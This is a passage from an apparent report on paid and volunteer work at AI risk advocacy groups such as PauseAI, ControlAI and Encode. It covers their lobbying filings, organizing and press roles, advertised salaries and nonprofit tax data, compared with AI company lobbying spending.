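The lobbyists named in these reports often have much more political experience than ControlAI requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) named two lobbyists in its report for the third quarter of 2024: Douglass Calidas, who had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked in the White House budget office and as chief economist of a Senate committee.

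A second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey H. Starr, names seven lobbyists, all former members of Congress or congressional staff. The report is very likely AI Policy Network's, since its wording about "uncontrolled superintelligence" closely matches that group's other filings. Two of the lobbyists, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, are former Republican congressmen. Three others worked for Republicans and two for Democrats, so ControlAI is not the only group that wants people who can talk to Republicans.

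The same report lists more than 20 bills, on subjects including chip exports, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the testing of advanced AI. Nobody could follow all of these closely while also sending dozens of cold emails a day. The lobbyists may divide the bills among themselves, but the report lists all seven lobbyists under every issue area, so it doesn't show who works on which bills.

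Encode's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025 lists both Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen as working on the defense bill. Gandhi alone lobbied the Senate under the "government issues" heading, which covered a provision to override state AI laws, and Billen handled the same provision under "science and technology". Neither had a past government post to declare, so this kind of job does not require experience in Congress.

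A named lobbyist may not be on the group's staff. AI Policy Network has hired the firm Skyline Capitol, and some of the seven named lobbyists may work there. Kyle House Group, a firm that represents the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, had 12 clients in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Four of the firm's lobbyists appear in the reports for the fund, but they presumably spent much of their time on other clients.

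ControlAI also used outside lobbyists before it built a team in Washington. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI*, a database page from 2024 or earlier, lists former congressional aides who lobbied for the group on three bills about deepfakes. Hiring a firm lets a small group start lobbying Congress without recruiting staff, but it creates no jobs at the group itself.

### What advocacy groups and AI companies spend

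AI companies spend far more on lobbying than these groups do. The figures below cover different periods, and some are totals for several quarters, so they show only the rough scale.

| Organization | Period | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Second quarter of 2025 | $50,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Third quarter of 2024 | $230,000 |
| AI Policy Network, through Skyline Capitol | Four filings | $130,000 |
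| Future of Life Institute, through the law firm Dentons | All filings through March 2026 | About $450,000 |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Third quarter of 2026 | About $7.5 million |

The totals for outside firms come from Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* and *Future of Life Institute*, which add up the amounts in each client's filings. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists another $90,000 over three filings for Encode's work with the firm TheGroup DC.

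Adding such fees to a group's own reported spending without checking the dates can count the same money twice, because an organization that lobbies for itself is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its own total. This makes the spending of Americans for Responsible Innovation hard to determine. Legis1 put it at $2.81 million since April 2024 and listed $980,000 in fees to three firms. If the total covers the seven quarters to the end of 2025, it averages about $400,000 a quarter, or about $260,000 if the fees were counted twice.

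In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about 19 times as much on lobbying as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in an average quarter by the higher estimate, or about 29 times as much by the lower one. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that the three companies' spending had risen 23 percent from the previous quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

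Technology companies also have far more lobbyists than the advocacy groups. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* counted 324 lobbyists paid by six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. The reports from the three advocacy groups above name 11 in total, though for different quarters. Across all industries, 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025 worked at least partly on AI, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reports that these 3,570 overwhelmingly represented corporate interests.

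These comparisons overstate how outnumbered the advocates are on any one safety bill, because companies also lobby on many other issues. Meta's total covers all its federal lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, defense purchasing and AI in health care among Anthropic's topics, along with safety standards. Anthropic also faced an urgent problem after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic spent 26 percent more on lobbying in the second quarter than in the first.

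POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But even a company that supports safety rules will have its own view of what those rules should require, and it can afford more people to argue for that view than an advocacy group can.

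The sums also give a rough idea of how many jobs there are. Encode's $50,000 a quarter is $200,000 a year, which might cover one or two people and their overheads. Encode named two lobbyists, so at least one probably spent much of their time on other work. A group with a small lobbying budget may well want someone who can also write, speak to the press or work on state bills.

### Gaps in the advertisements and reports

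An advertisement describes the employee a group hopes to find, who may be quite different from the person it hires. Advertisements are also a poor guide to how many posts exist, because one advertisement may lead to several hires and some groups may fill posts through personal contacts without advertising. ControlAI's advertisements do mention the rejection and the evening work, which suggests that it wants to deter people who would soon leave.

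The lobbying reports cover people who actually did the work, but in little detail. They give one sum for the whole organization, not each lobbyist's pay or hours. They show that someone contacted the Senate but not which senator's office. They list bills without stating whether the lobbyist supported or opposed them, although that is often easy to guess.

Lobbying disclosures can also be vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation described most of its work in the third quarter of 2024 as "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence" and other new technologies. Moore warns that some filings describe AI lobbying in other terms, so a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss part of it.

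Federal reports also omit most work on state bills, which is the main work of Secure AI Project and a large part of Encode's. A lobbyist who spent a year in Sacramento or Albany might never appear in a federal report. The reports also contain little about appeals to the public. For example, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in support of a ban on superintelligence, but this work does not count as lobbying under the act.

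## Organizing, campaigning and press jobs in advertisements

Organizers recruit, train and coordinate volunteers and local groups. Campaigners plan and run public actions, such as petitions, protests and open letters, in support of a stated demand, and press staff try to get journalists to cover these actions. At a small group, one employee may do all three jobs. PauseAI, for example, sought a UK director on a 12-month contract to start local groups, run national campaigns, brief parliamentarians and speak to the press. Volunteers do much of the same work, so a list of duties rarely shows whether a post is paid.

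### Organizers

PauseAI (2024) advertised its first paid job, an organizing director, when it had about 2,000 members and more than 100 registered volunteers, some of them full-time. The director would coach local groups, design a structure for working with them, and make videos and social media posts.

By the following year, the job was larger and more managerial. PauseAI's *Organizing Director Vacancy* (2025) lists the duties as planning how to recruit and keep volunteers, running international campaigns, mentoring the leaders of national chapters, training people at conferences and raising money. That is a lot for one person, especially as PauseAI was willing to discuss a 32-hour week.

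PauseAI's national directors each do similar work in one country. PauseAI told applicants for the UK post that their success would depend largely on how many active members they helped recruit and coordinate. The French post had an extra difficulty, because a volunteer association with its own board and strategy already ran PauseAI in France. *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)* states that the director would report to the international office, coordinate closely with the French board, and refine the existing strategy rather than write a new one. Someone who wanted to build an organization their own way would probably have found this frustrating.

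In *Community Manager (Vacancy)*, PauseAI also sought a part-time manager for its server on Discord, a chat platform. The manager would welcome new members, moderate discussions and encourage people to move from talking online to taking part in campaigns. PauseAI temporarily closed the vacancy because so many people had applied.

Humans in Control wanted an organizer with a much stronger record. Its advertisement, *Grassroots Engagement Director*, written when the group was just starting, calls for at least three years of leading successful grassroots campaigns and experience of building a group from nothing to more than 1,000 active volunteers. Given how small PauseAI was in 2024, hardly anyone could have met that standard through AI campaigning alone. Candidates would have had to come from other movements, as Humans in Control's present director did.

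The group's later advertisements are each for someone to build one part of the program. Humans in Control's *State Organizer* is for a post in New Hampshire, where the group had no volunteers. The organizer would recruit among parents, veterans, workers and religious communities, and the group especially wanted someone who could organize in conservative or politically mixed places. New Hampshire votes early in presidential primaries, and Humans in Control is concentrating on such states because it wants candidates in the 2028 election to take positions on AI. *Distributed Organizing Manager* is for a remote, nationwide post. The manager's first task is to make sure that people who sign up online hear back, take one action, return for another and can then take on more responsibility.

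Some employers distinguish organizing from mobilizing, which means turning out people who already agree. *Michigan Organizer*, a 2026 advertisement, offers a six-month contract with an unnamed left-of-center group that split off from Humans First, a campaign group that now organizes conservatives. The employee would spend most days in one-on-one conversations, often inside a union or another existing organization, looking for people whom others already trust. They would also run "structure tests", asking supporters for steadily larger commitments to see who follows through. Candidates had to include among their references a leader they had developed.

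### Founding a local group and measuring it

PauseAI Germany starts a local group with a single event. PauseAI's leaders describe the procedure as follows:

1. A leader comes forward from among the volunteers, or the chapter finds one through local AI safety groups or effective altruism groups, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.
2. A volunteer who manages local groups full time plans the first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online.
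3. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter adds it to a table of performance figures.
4. The chapter suggests topics and activities for later meetings if the group wants them, and tries to keep the group stable if its leader has to leave.

Some PauseAI groups ended because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away, so the German chapter's help after a new group's first event may matter as much as the event itself.

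Local organizers mostly recruit volunteers and delegate work to them. In its guide to local organizing, PauseAI advises organizers to find a partner, start with friends and colleagues, and always invite people to something specific, such as a meeting the next evening. The organizer then meets each new volunteer one-on-one to learn what they would like to do and offers them a defined role. PauseAI also recommends setting numerical goals, such as 10 volunteers, 50 letters to congressional offices and 3 articles in local news outlets.

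PauseAI UK waits until a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers before launching a group there. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the person who runs the chapter, local groups give a standard talk to one audience after another, meet their members of Parliament, advertise protests, and arrange transport to them.

PauseAI sets monthly targets for its national chapters. A chapter with up to 20 active members should gain at least 5 sign-ups a month, one with 20 to 50 should gain 10, and a larger one should gain 20. Every chapter should also collect 20 signatures, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action each month, and stage a public protest each quarter. If a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organizing director contacts it, and it may lose its chapter status. PauseAI accepts that not every chapter will meet every target.

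Sign-ups are easy to count, but a chapter could reach its target every month while the same five people did all the work. Humans in Control cares more about whether volunteers stay, take real responsibility and build teams that no longer need close direction from staff. In its 2026 announcement, the group said it was too early to tell. It had earlier planned to tie its grassroots director's bonuses to "movement growth metrics", which could have encouraged the director to collect names. Its state organizers must report retention and leadership development as well as recruitment, which is a better set of measures.

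### Running a coordinated campaign

At PauseAI, organizers also run the campaigns. According to its page on structure, the executive team chooses the theme after consulting chapter heads, the organizing director is responsible for carrying it out, and each chapter adapts it to its own country.

Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first campaign of this kind, which concerned the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. PauseAI wrote a petition, offered it in several languages, and set up a web page from which supporters could also email their own country's policymakers. The email tool, Activoice, needs a list of targets for each country, and each chapter kept its own. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* has links for 13 countries and a note that the German version was still under construction.

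Supporters who used the tool chose a country, answered a couple of questions, checked a drafted message and sent it from their own email address. PauseAI estimated that this took about a minute. On February 12, with the petition at 1,000 signatures and the summit days away, PauseAI asked the people who had signed to share the petition and send an email as well (*1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!*, 2026). Petitions are useful partly because campaigners can ask everyone who signs to do something more.

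PauseAI's campaign called for mandatory independent safety evaluations, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries, but not for a pause. More people could probably agree to these milder demands than to a pause, but their signatures are weak evidence of support for one.

PauseAI's leaders report thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries and thousands of signatures. One person can write to several officials, so there may have been far fewer participants than emails. Before the summit, PauseAI promised to publish how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted, but its leaders' later summary gives only these rough totals. They reasonably consider the campaign a successful test of their infrastructure, and the tool did give PauseAI its first real participation figures. The totals don't show whether any government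 changed its position.

A national director may have to manage many more activities at once. For PauseAI's next coordinated campaign, on AI and jobs, the French chapter ran a public survey that *Le Monde* reported, published an op-ed, prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails, held simultaneous demonstrations in several cities, brought in six partner organizations and collected more than 70 personal accounts.

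PauseAI UK schedules a conference or talk close to the date of a protest, because people sign up for talks more readily than for protests. It then invites everyone who registered for the event to join the protest. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a plan to use this method for a London protest at least twice as large as the one in February 2026.

### Organizing an open letter

Most of the work on an open letter is finding people to sign it. PauseAI's *Lobby tips* says the first signature is the hardest to get and that a prominent first signer makes the others easier to get. It also warns that publishing a letter can backfire if it makes the government defensive, and recommends asking local lobbyists first.

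The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement asking governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, took a team to organize. Its early endorsers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleague Mark Nitzberg. Its acknowledgments credit at least seven people with work on signatures. Two identified the most important people to approach, one collected signatures in Italy, one managed the signatories overall, and others dealt with policymakers and civil society groups. Four more credits are for writing and revising the answers to common questions. The organizers released the statement during the UN General Assembly, when many diplomats and journalists were in one place (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

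PauseAI UK organized a smaller open letter with far fewer people. The letter, published in August 2025, was addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Sixty-three politicians signed it, and several of the members of Parliament among them later spoke in a debate that PauseAI UK had proposed. PauseAI UK sent every member a memo before the debate and drafted some of the speeches. *One year of PauseAI UK* also notes that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

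Campaigners can also use a letter to get supporters to meet politicians. PauseAI UK wrote a letter to the prime minister and a policy briefing for a campaign to make AI companies liable for the harm their models cause, then asked supporters to meet their members of Parliament and ask them to sign the letter. One supporter, writing in *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, had never contacted an MP and had found the idea daunting, but said PauseAI UK's email builder and briefing made it surprisingly easy. A good campaigner spends a lot of time making such tasks easier for supporters.

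### Press staff

ControlAI's *Media Relations Officer* (2026) advertises a job in London getting journalists to cover the risk of extinction from superintelligence and ControlAI's work on it. The officer contacts news journalists and people in television, radio and podcasts every day to book meetings for colleagues. The officer also drafts pitches, press releases and op-eds, and prepares a daily roundup of AI news for the whole team. Much of the work depends on that morning's news, so ControlAI wants someone who writes well under time pressure and knows when a journalist will take a story.

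Press officers need campaigners to give them something to pitch. *TIME* ran an article about the letter to Hassabis, which was news because dozens of politicians accused a large company of breaking a promise. A press officer would have a harder time pitching only the general claim that superintelligence is dangerous.

Press work is a smaller part of PauseAI's communications job. The director coordinates with journalists and prepares spokespeople, but also sets the organization's message, designs a system for following AI news, produces content and trains volunteers to speak for the movement. PauseAI's *Communications Director Vacancy* (2025) lists press experience as only "a plus." Humans in Control's *Communications Director* lists media contacts across the political spectrum and experience testing different versions of a message as advantages.

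### Where paid work ends

In PauseAI's international office, paid staff are responsible for each team and volunteers do much of the daily work. PauseAI pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important, while other chapters have volunteer leaders or employ their own. It lists unpaid roles of 2 to 5 hours a week, mostly for three months, hosting welcome calls, writing the newsletter, editing videos or maintaining software. One volunteer contacts influencers and journalists to get interviews for the chief executive and national directors. ControlAI pays its media relations officer to do much the same task.

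PauseAI US relies on unpaid local leaders to hold public events, meet elected officials and build relationships with local media. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, De Simone (2025) estimated that this takes 5 to 10 hours a week. De Simone welcomed undergraduates with a few months of campus organizing experience, and also offered an unpaid summer internship. PauseAI US's *Local Group Leader* appears to be a later version of the advertisement. According to an AI-written summary, it describes a role that is still unpaid but takes 5 to 15 hours a week and requires strong organizing experience.

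Some chapters have no employees. In its grant application on Manifund, a website for funding projects, PauseAI Australia described a core team of ten volunteers who together worked about 45 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job.

Unpaid work can lead to a job. Maxime Fournes volunteered full time for two years before he became PauseAI's chief executive, but he had already worked in deep learning for about ten years, some of it in quantitative finance. Such jobs usually pay enough for someone to save up two years of living expenses. A community organizer, who may be better qualified to run a movement, is much less likely to have those savings. Part-time volunteering is open to more people, although 10 hours a week is still hard for someone with a full-time job and children.

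PauseAI offers volunteers a stipend of €2,100 a year for an average of 8 hours a week, or about €5 an hour, which also has to cover travel and flyers. In a December appeal, it sought €21,000 to fund at least ten stipends for 2026, arguing that €175 a month lets a volunteer who has a few hours on weekends devote "real time" to the work. That amount would not replace the wages from one day of work a week in most of western Europe, though it may be enough for a student with low expenses. PauseAI also offers project grants of less than €1,000, and acknowledges that many of its volunteers cannot work for long without an income.

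*Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* offers campaigners a stipend and free food and accommodation. They don't have to pay rent, but only people who are free to move can accept the offer.

It is hard to know how often volunteering leads to paid work. About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, while its paid team is small. Most of them presumably don't want a job, but even if one in a hundred did, there would be 24 new candidates a year. PauseAI's leaders say they deliberately hired experienced movement builders for the executive team and as country organizers. Experience from another campaign may therefore help an applicant more than a long period of volunteering at PauseAI.

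Volunteering is still a good way to find out whether the work suits someone. A volunteer who works in IT automation, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, felt unsuited to advocacy in temperament and skills, and found its metrics vaguer than those at work. Even getting started can be slow. *Best way to start a local group* describes an application to found a PauseAI US chapter that had gone unanswered for more than a month.

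### Skills compared with public affairs

Senior organizing posts require more experience than ControlAI's policy advisor posts. *Organizing Director*, a 2026 advertisement from a new US advocacy group, has the strictest requirement, more than ten years of organizing experience.

| Job | Experience wanted | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI organizing director, 2025 | Leadership in community organizing, activism or online communities | Some understanding, but not expertise |
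| Humans in Control grassroots director | Three years of leading campaigns and a record of building to 1,000 volunteers | Concern about the risks |
| Organizing director at a new US group, 2026 | Ten years in organizing, with senior responsibility | Willingness to learn |
| ControlAI media relations officer, 2026 | None required, though a newsroom or political campaign is useful | Not required |
| ControlAI policy advisor, 2026 | None required, though political or security experience is useful | Not required |

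Some of this gap is due to seniority, since the organizers in the table are directors and the ControlAI employees are not. But a new policy advisor can also learn by watching a colleague give a briefing, while someone hired to start a volunteer program has no colleague to learn from. Lobbying on bills can require just as much experience, as the former congressmen and congressional staff in the lobbying reports show.

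ControlAI's press and policy jobs are the easiest to compare because they share an employer and are similarly senior. ControlAI looks for much the same temperament in both, but the press officer has to write faster, and the policy advisor has to be credible with lawmakers. Organizers need patience with people more than speed, and they have to enjoy delegating.

Policy posts at the grassroots groups are closer to research. The duties in PauseAI's *Policy Director (Vacancy)* include analyzing regulation and developing detailed positions, as well as training volunteer lobbyists. Humans in Control's *Political Director* requires a sophisticated understanding of AI risks and politics. An organizer at either group could do well knowing much less about AI.

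### Which posts became jobs

An advertisement shows that a group wanted to hire someone, but often not whether it did. PauseAI filled its organizing post, as a later advertisement by PauseAI (2024) mentions an organizing director as its one paid employee. PauseAI's page about its structure names Irina Tavera as organizing director and Jonathan Moody as communications director. PauseAI has also closed its vacancy for a policy director, but the page lists nobody in that role, and in 2026 its leaders included a policy director among the people they would hire with more money. PauseAI probably never filled the post, or filled it only briefly.

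Some advertisements were drafts. Humans in Control listed the grassroots director's base salary as "$XXX" and marked the political director's page as under construction. The founder also offered the grassroots post as a possible cofounder role.

Counting employers is difficult too. The Michigan and organizing director advertisements don't name the groups that are hiring, but they use very similar language about freedom, an economy that works for everyone and superintelligence. The careers page of Irreplaceable, which says the group is not actively hiring, lists nearly the same aims. All three may well belong to one employer, so counting them separately could overstate the number of employers.

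*Distributed Organizer Contractor* advertised contracts to recruit and coach students for walkouts on more than 100 US campuses in October 2026, with each organizer responsible for about a dozen main campuses. Covering 100 campuses at that rate would take eight or nine organizers, or fewer if many campuses signed up on their own. The contracts began in September and lasted six to eight weeks, so a December staff count would miss all of them.

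## Pay in advertisements and in tax filings

AI risk advocacy groups have advertised salaries from about $46,000 to $300,000 a year. The lowest are at PauseAI, and the highest is for the executive director of a new US group. US tax returns show that a few people with long careers in Washington earn much more than the advertised salaries, in one case $463,000.

Among groups seeking a pause, PauseAI and PauseAI US pay less than groups working on moderate bills, but ControlAI pays about as much as those policy groups do. A group's budget seems to affect pay more than its demands do.

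### Advertised salaries

PauseAI offered €40,000 to €60,000 for its communications director and €45,000 to €60,000 for its policy director. For the policy job, it preferred candidates who had worked in government, for a regulator or in a lobby group. ControlAI offered £55,000 to £85,000 for a policy advisor in London, a job with less responsibility. That post was permanent, according to *ControlAI is hiring for Policy Advisor*, a notice on the website of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

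Salaries are higher in the United States, even for junior staff. Future of Life Institute's *Communications Associate* (2026) offers $75,000 to $115,000 to someone with at least two years of experience in communications or a similar field. The bottom of that range is higher than the top of both PauseAI ranges, and would remain so at any exchange rate below $1.25 to the euro. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Analyst* (2024) offers $85,000 to $95,000. Future of Life Institute's policy staff can earn more, but its *US Policy Team Member (two roles)* requires experience working for or lobbying federal officials.

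The best-paid posts go to people who can run a whole program or organization. They include Evitable's *Head of Communications* and Encode's *Head of Operations* and *Director of Federal Affairs*. The highest salary is for the *Executive Director* of New Grassroots AI Org, the left-of-center group that split off from Humans First.

The table converts pay at assumed rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound, so small differences between European and US posts mean little.

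| Employer | Post | Place | Year | Yearly pay | Hours and contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Communications director | Remote | 2025 | $46,000–69,000 (€40,000–60,000) | Full-time, 32 hours negotiable |
| PauseAI | Policy director | London preferred | Undated | $52,000–69,000 (€45,000–60,000) | 12 months, extension possible |
| ControlAI | Policy advisor | London | 2025 | $73,000–113,000 (£55,000–85,000) | Full-time, permanent |
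| ControlAI | Media relations officer | London | 2026 | $80,000–106,000 (£60,000–80,000) | Full-time |
| Future of Life Institute | Communications associate | Remote, US | 2026 | $75,000–115,000 | Not stated |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Policy analyst | US | 2024 | $85,000–95,000 | Full-time |
| Future of Life Institute | US policy team member | Washington | 2026 | $85,000–195,000 | Full-time |
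| ControlAI | Policy advisor | Washington | 2026 | $90,000–160,000 | Full-time |
| Evitable | Head of communications | Berkeley | 2026 | $140,000–175,000 | Full-time |
| Unnamed new US group | Organizing director | New York or San Francisco preferred | 2026 | $150,000–175,000 | Not stated |
| Encode | Head of operations | Washington or remote | 2026 | $170,000–200,000 | Full-time |
| Encode | Director of federal affairs | Washington | 2026 | $175,000–210,000 | Full-time |
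| New Grassroots AI Org | Executive director | Remote, US | 2026 | $250,000–300,000 | Full-time |

Applicants are unlikely to be offered the top of a wide pay range. ControlAI says that most of its Washington advisors will start in the lower half of its range, at $90,000 to $125,000, and that the upper end is for senior policy advisors. The Future of Life Institute does not say where its policy staff will start, but its director of US policy received about $203,000 in 2024, including benefits. A new member of the team is therefore unlikely to get $195,000 unless the institute has raised its pay a lot since then.

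### Contracts and benefits

PauseAI's policy director is the only post in the table with an end date. Most of the US advertisements give no duration, but an open-ended job in the United States is less secure than a European may expect, because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

Benefits differ more than one would expect from the salaries. Encode pays all of an employee's health, dental and vision insurance premiums and half the premiums for a spouse and dependents. It also puts 6 percent of salary into a retirement plan whether or not the employee contributes, which is worth $10,500 a year to someone earning $175,000. The new group looking for an organizing director covers the whole family's insurance but contributes only 3 percent to retirement. For a parent, the insurance may well be worth more, since family coverage in the United States can cost over $20,000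 a year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation pays 85 percent of insurance premiums for employees, partners and dependents. Its analysts also get $300 a month toward wellness and home utilities, and up to $2,500 a year for training. It matches retirement contributions up to 6 percent, while Evitable's match is 2 percent.

In London, ControlAI offers pension contributions of up to 5 percent, catered lunches and 25 days of holiday plus public holidays. Neither of PauseAI's advertisements for directors lists any benefits, although the one for a communications director offers €500 to anyone who refers a successful candidate.

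Encode warns that more than 40 hours a week is standard and that its director of federal affairs must sometimes work weekends. PauseAI was willing to discuss a 32-hour week for its communications director, but did not say whether the salary would also be reduced.

### Pay in US tax returns

Tax returns show what some people actually earned. On its Form 990, a US nonprofit has to list the pay of its officers and board members whatever they earn, key employees who earn more than $150,000, and up to five other employees who earn more than $100,000. Everyone else's pay appears only as part of a total. The form therefore doesn't show individual pay for a policy analyst earning $90,000, or for almost any organizer, assistant or junior press officer in the field.

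The figures below are for 2024. They come from Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofit tax returns, for the first three groups, and from ProPublica for the Future of Life Institute. Individual pay includes benefits where the group reported them.

| Group | Executive director | Other listed staff | Total payroll | Employees | Payroll per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Not listed | None | $206,554 | 3 | $68,851 |
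| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $293,975 | Senior policy counsel, $132,280 | $570,202 | 4 | $142,551 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $260,860 | Two senior vice presidents, $463,054 and $268,711; chief of staff, $102,711 | $1,353,285 | 8 | $169,161 |
| Future of Life Institute | $513,622 | Five directors, $201,500 to $272,172 | $2,832,711 (salaries only) | Not given | Unknown |

The Center for AI Safety itself paid its executive director about $321,000 and its policy lead about $213,000 that year, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

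The best-paid person at Americans for Responsible Innovation was a lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, the former Senate chief of staff named in its lobbying report. He earned $463,054, about $200,000 more than the executive director. Satya Thallam, the other senior vice president, joined in May and earned $268,711, or roughly $400,000 a year if he worked for eight months. These salaries help explain why a group might hire a lobbying firm, since the same tax return shows that one firm cost $240,000 for a year's work and another cost $227,500.

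Some people with titles at these organizations are unpaid. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, worked about 10 hours a week without pay, and Dan Hendrycks worked about 5 unpaid hours a week at the Action Fund.

PauseAI US lists only its five unpaid board members, so the pay of its executive director, Holly Elmore, does not appear. But according to Siviq, the group reported that no one earned more than $100,000. Elmore therefore earned no more than that from PauseAI US in 2024.

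The share of a group's budget that goes to its own staff also varies widely. Payroll was 83 percent of spending at PauseAI US, 52 percent at Americans for Responsible Innovation and 24 percent at the Action Fund. The Action Fund spent $501,237 on outside lobbying and $476,914 on legal fees, according to Siviq. As a result, it had only one more employee than PauseAI US despite having ten times the budget.

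### The delay in filing

These figures were old by late 2026. A return for a calendar year is due the following May, but a nonprofit can extend the deadline to November, and public databases add the figures later still. The IRS received the Action Fund's return for 2023 on November 15, 2024, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, added the figures the following January. On that schedule, the newest pay figures available in December 2026 would be for 2024.

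Many employers in this field have changed since then. Siviq's *Secure AI Project* shows a tax return for 2024 that the chief executive, Nick Beckstead, signed on October 30, 2025. The return lists him as working full time for no pay and reports no expenses. Secure AI Project had probably only just started, so the return doesn't indicate what the job pays now.

Audited accounts can come out sooner than tax returns. The auditor signed Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 in June 2026, and they are available in the German lobby register. The institute's payroll in 2025 was $5.0 million, well above the $2.8 million in salaries on its 2024 return, though the 2025 figure may include payroll taxes and benefits that the 2024 figure leaves out. One board member received $470,826 of the 2025 payroll, very likely the executive director, Anthony Aguirre, whose salary before benefits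 was $474,839 in 2024. If so, all of the increase went to other people, and most of it probably paid for new staff.

The institute said in its 2026 advertisements that it had more than 30 people. If all of them had been on the 2025 payroll, the average per person would have been at most $167,000. This estimate is weak because the institute was still hiring and pays some staff costs for related organizations, which later reimburse it.

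### Why payroll per employee misleads

Dividing payroll by the number of employees on Form 990 can give a badly wrong estimate of the missing junior salaries, because the form counts everyone who worked at the organization at any point in the year. A person who starts in November counts as one employee but adds only two months of pay.

At Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, the four listed employees account for 81 percent of payroll. The other four shared $167,221 in wages, an average of about $42,000. That average is very low for Washington, most likely because these employees joined around the middle of the year or later. The group was advertising for a policy analyst at $85,000 to $95,000 in the same year, and at $90,000 a year, $42,000 is less than six months' pay.

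Calidas's pay, by contrast, raises the average payroll per employee from $127,000 to $169,000. Neither figure is close to what an analyst would have earned in a full year.

The average for PauseAI US is too low for the same reason. Its tax return shows $185,810 in wages for three employees in 2024, or about $62,000 each. But in a fundraising appeal that November, PauseAI US (2024) said it had just hired its director of operations and put its salary costs for three people at $260,000 a year. That is about $87,000 each, 40 percent more than the tax return average. The appeal is the better guide to what the jobs paid, although the three salaries may have been quite different.

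Even a named person's pay can be misleading. Varun Krovi, who ran the Action Fund, received $80,208 in 2023 and $293,975 in 2024. The group was founded in 2023, so the first figure probably covers only a few months of work.

Payroll also includes the employer's payroll taxes and benefits, which an advertised salary leaves out. These make a smaller difference, and came to about 7 percent of the total at Americans for Responsible Innovation.

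### What the same people could earn elsewhere

AI companies pay experienced lobbyists more than most advocacy groups do. OpenAI offers $252,000 to $280,000 plus equity for its *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, a role that requires at least eight years of experience working with Republicans in the federal government. Encode's director of federal affairs, who needs much the same contacts, would earn $175,000 to $210,000. OpenAI's salary range is 44 percent higher at the bottom and a third higher at the top, and the equity could add much more.

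But an advocacy group can match an AI company's salary for someone it badly wants to hire. Calidas earned far more in 2024 than the top of OpenAI's range, before equity. Small groups could hardly afford this. His pay was nearly twice PauseAI US's total spending that year.

The evidence on congressional staff is indirect. Encode will pay more than its advertised maximum of $210,000 to people who have been chiefs of staff, committee staff directors or chief counsels in Congress, presumably because it expects that this may not be enough to attract them. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute recruit junior congressional staff at starting salaries of around $85,000 to $90,000.

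Research groups that also brief Congress pay about the same as advocacy groups. Palisade Research offers its *Congressional Policy Lead* $120,000 to $180,000 in Washington. The midpoint is $150,000, compared with $140,000 for the Future of Life Institute's policy staff and $125,000 for ControlAI's, whose jobs require less experience.

Charities that work on other causes can pay similar salaries. Protect Democracy offers $141,100 to $160,000 for an experienced *Tech Policy Strategist (AI for Democracy Action Lab)*, who can work anywhere in the United States. The organizing director at the new US group would earn slightly more, but that role requires ten years of experience and includes managing other organizers.

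### Whether pause-oriented groups pay less

PauseAI pays less than Encode, but the gap is weak evidence that campaigning for a pause pays badly. PauseAI recruits largely in Europe and has very little money, while Encode's advertisements are for senior jobs in Washington.

ControlAI's advertisements give a rough measure of how pay differs by country. In 2025, it advertised almost the same job in London and the US, in both cases ideally for someone with a relevant degree and two years of experience. The US job, *(US) Policy Advisor*, pays $100,000 to $150,000. The midpoint of that range is about a third higher than the midpoint of the London range.

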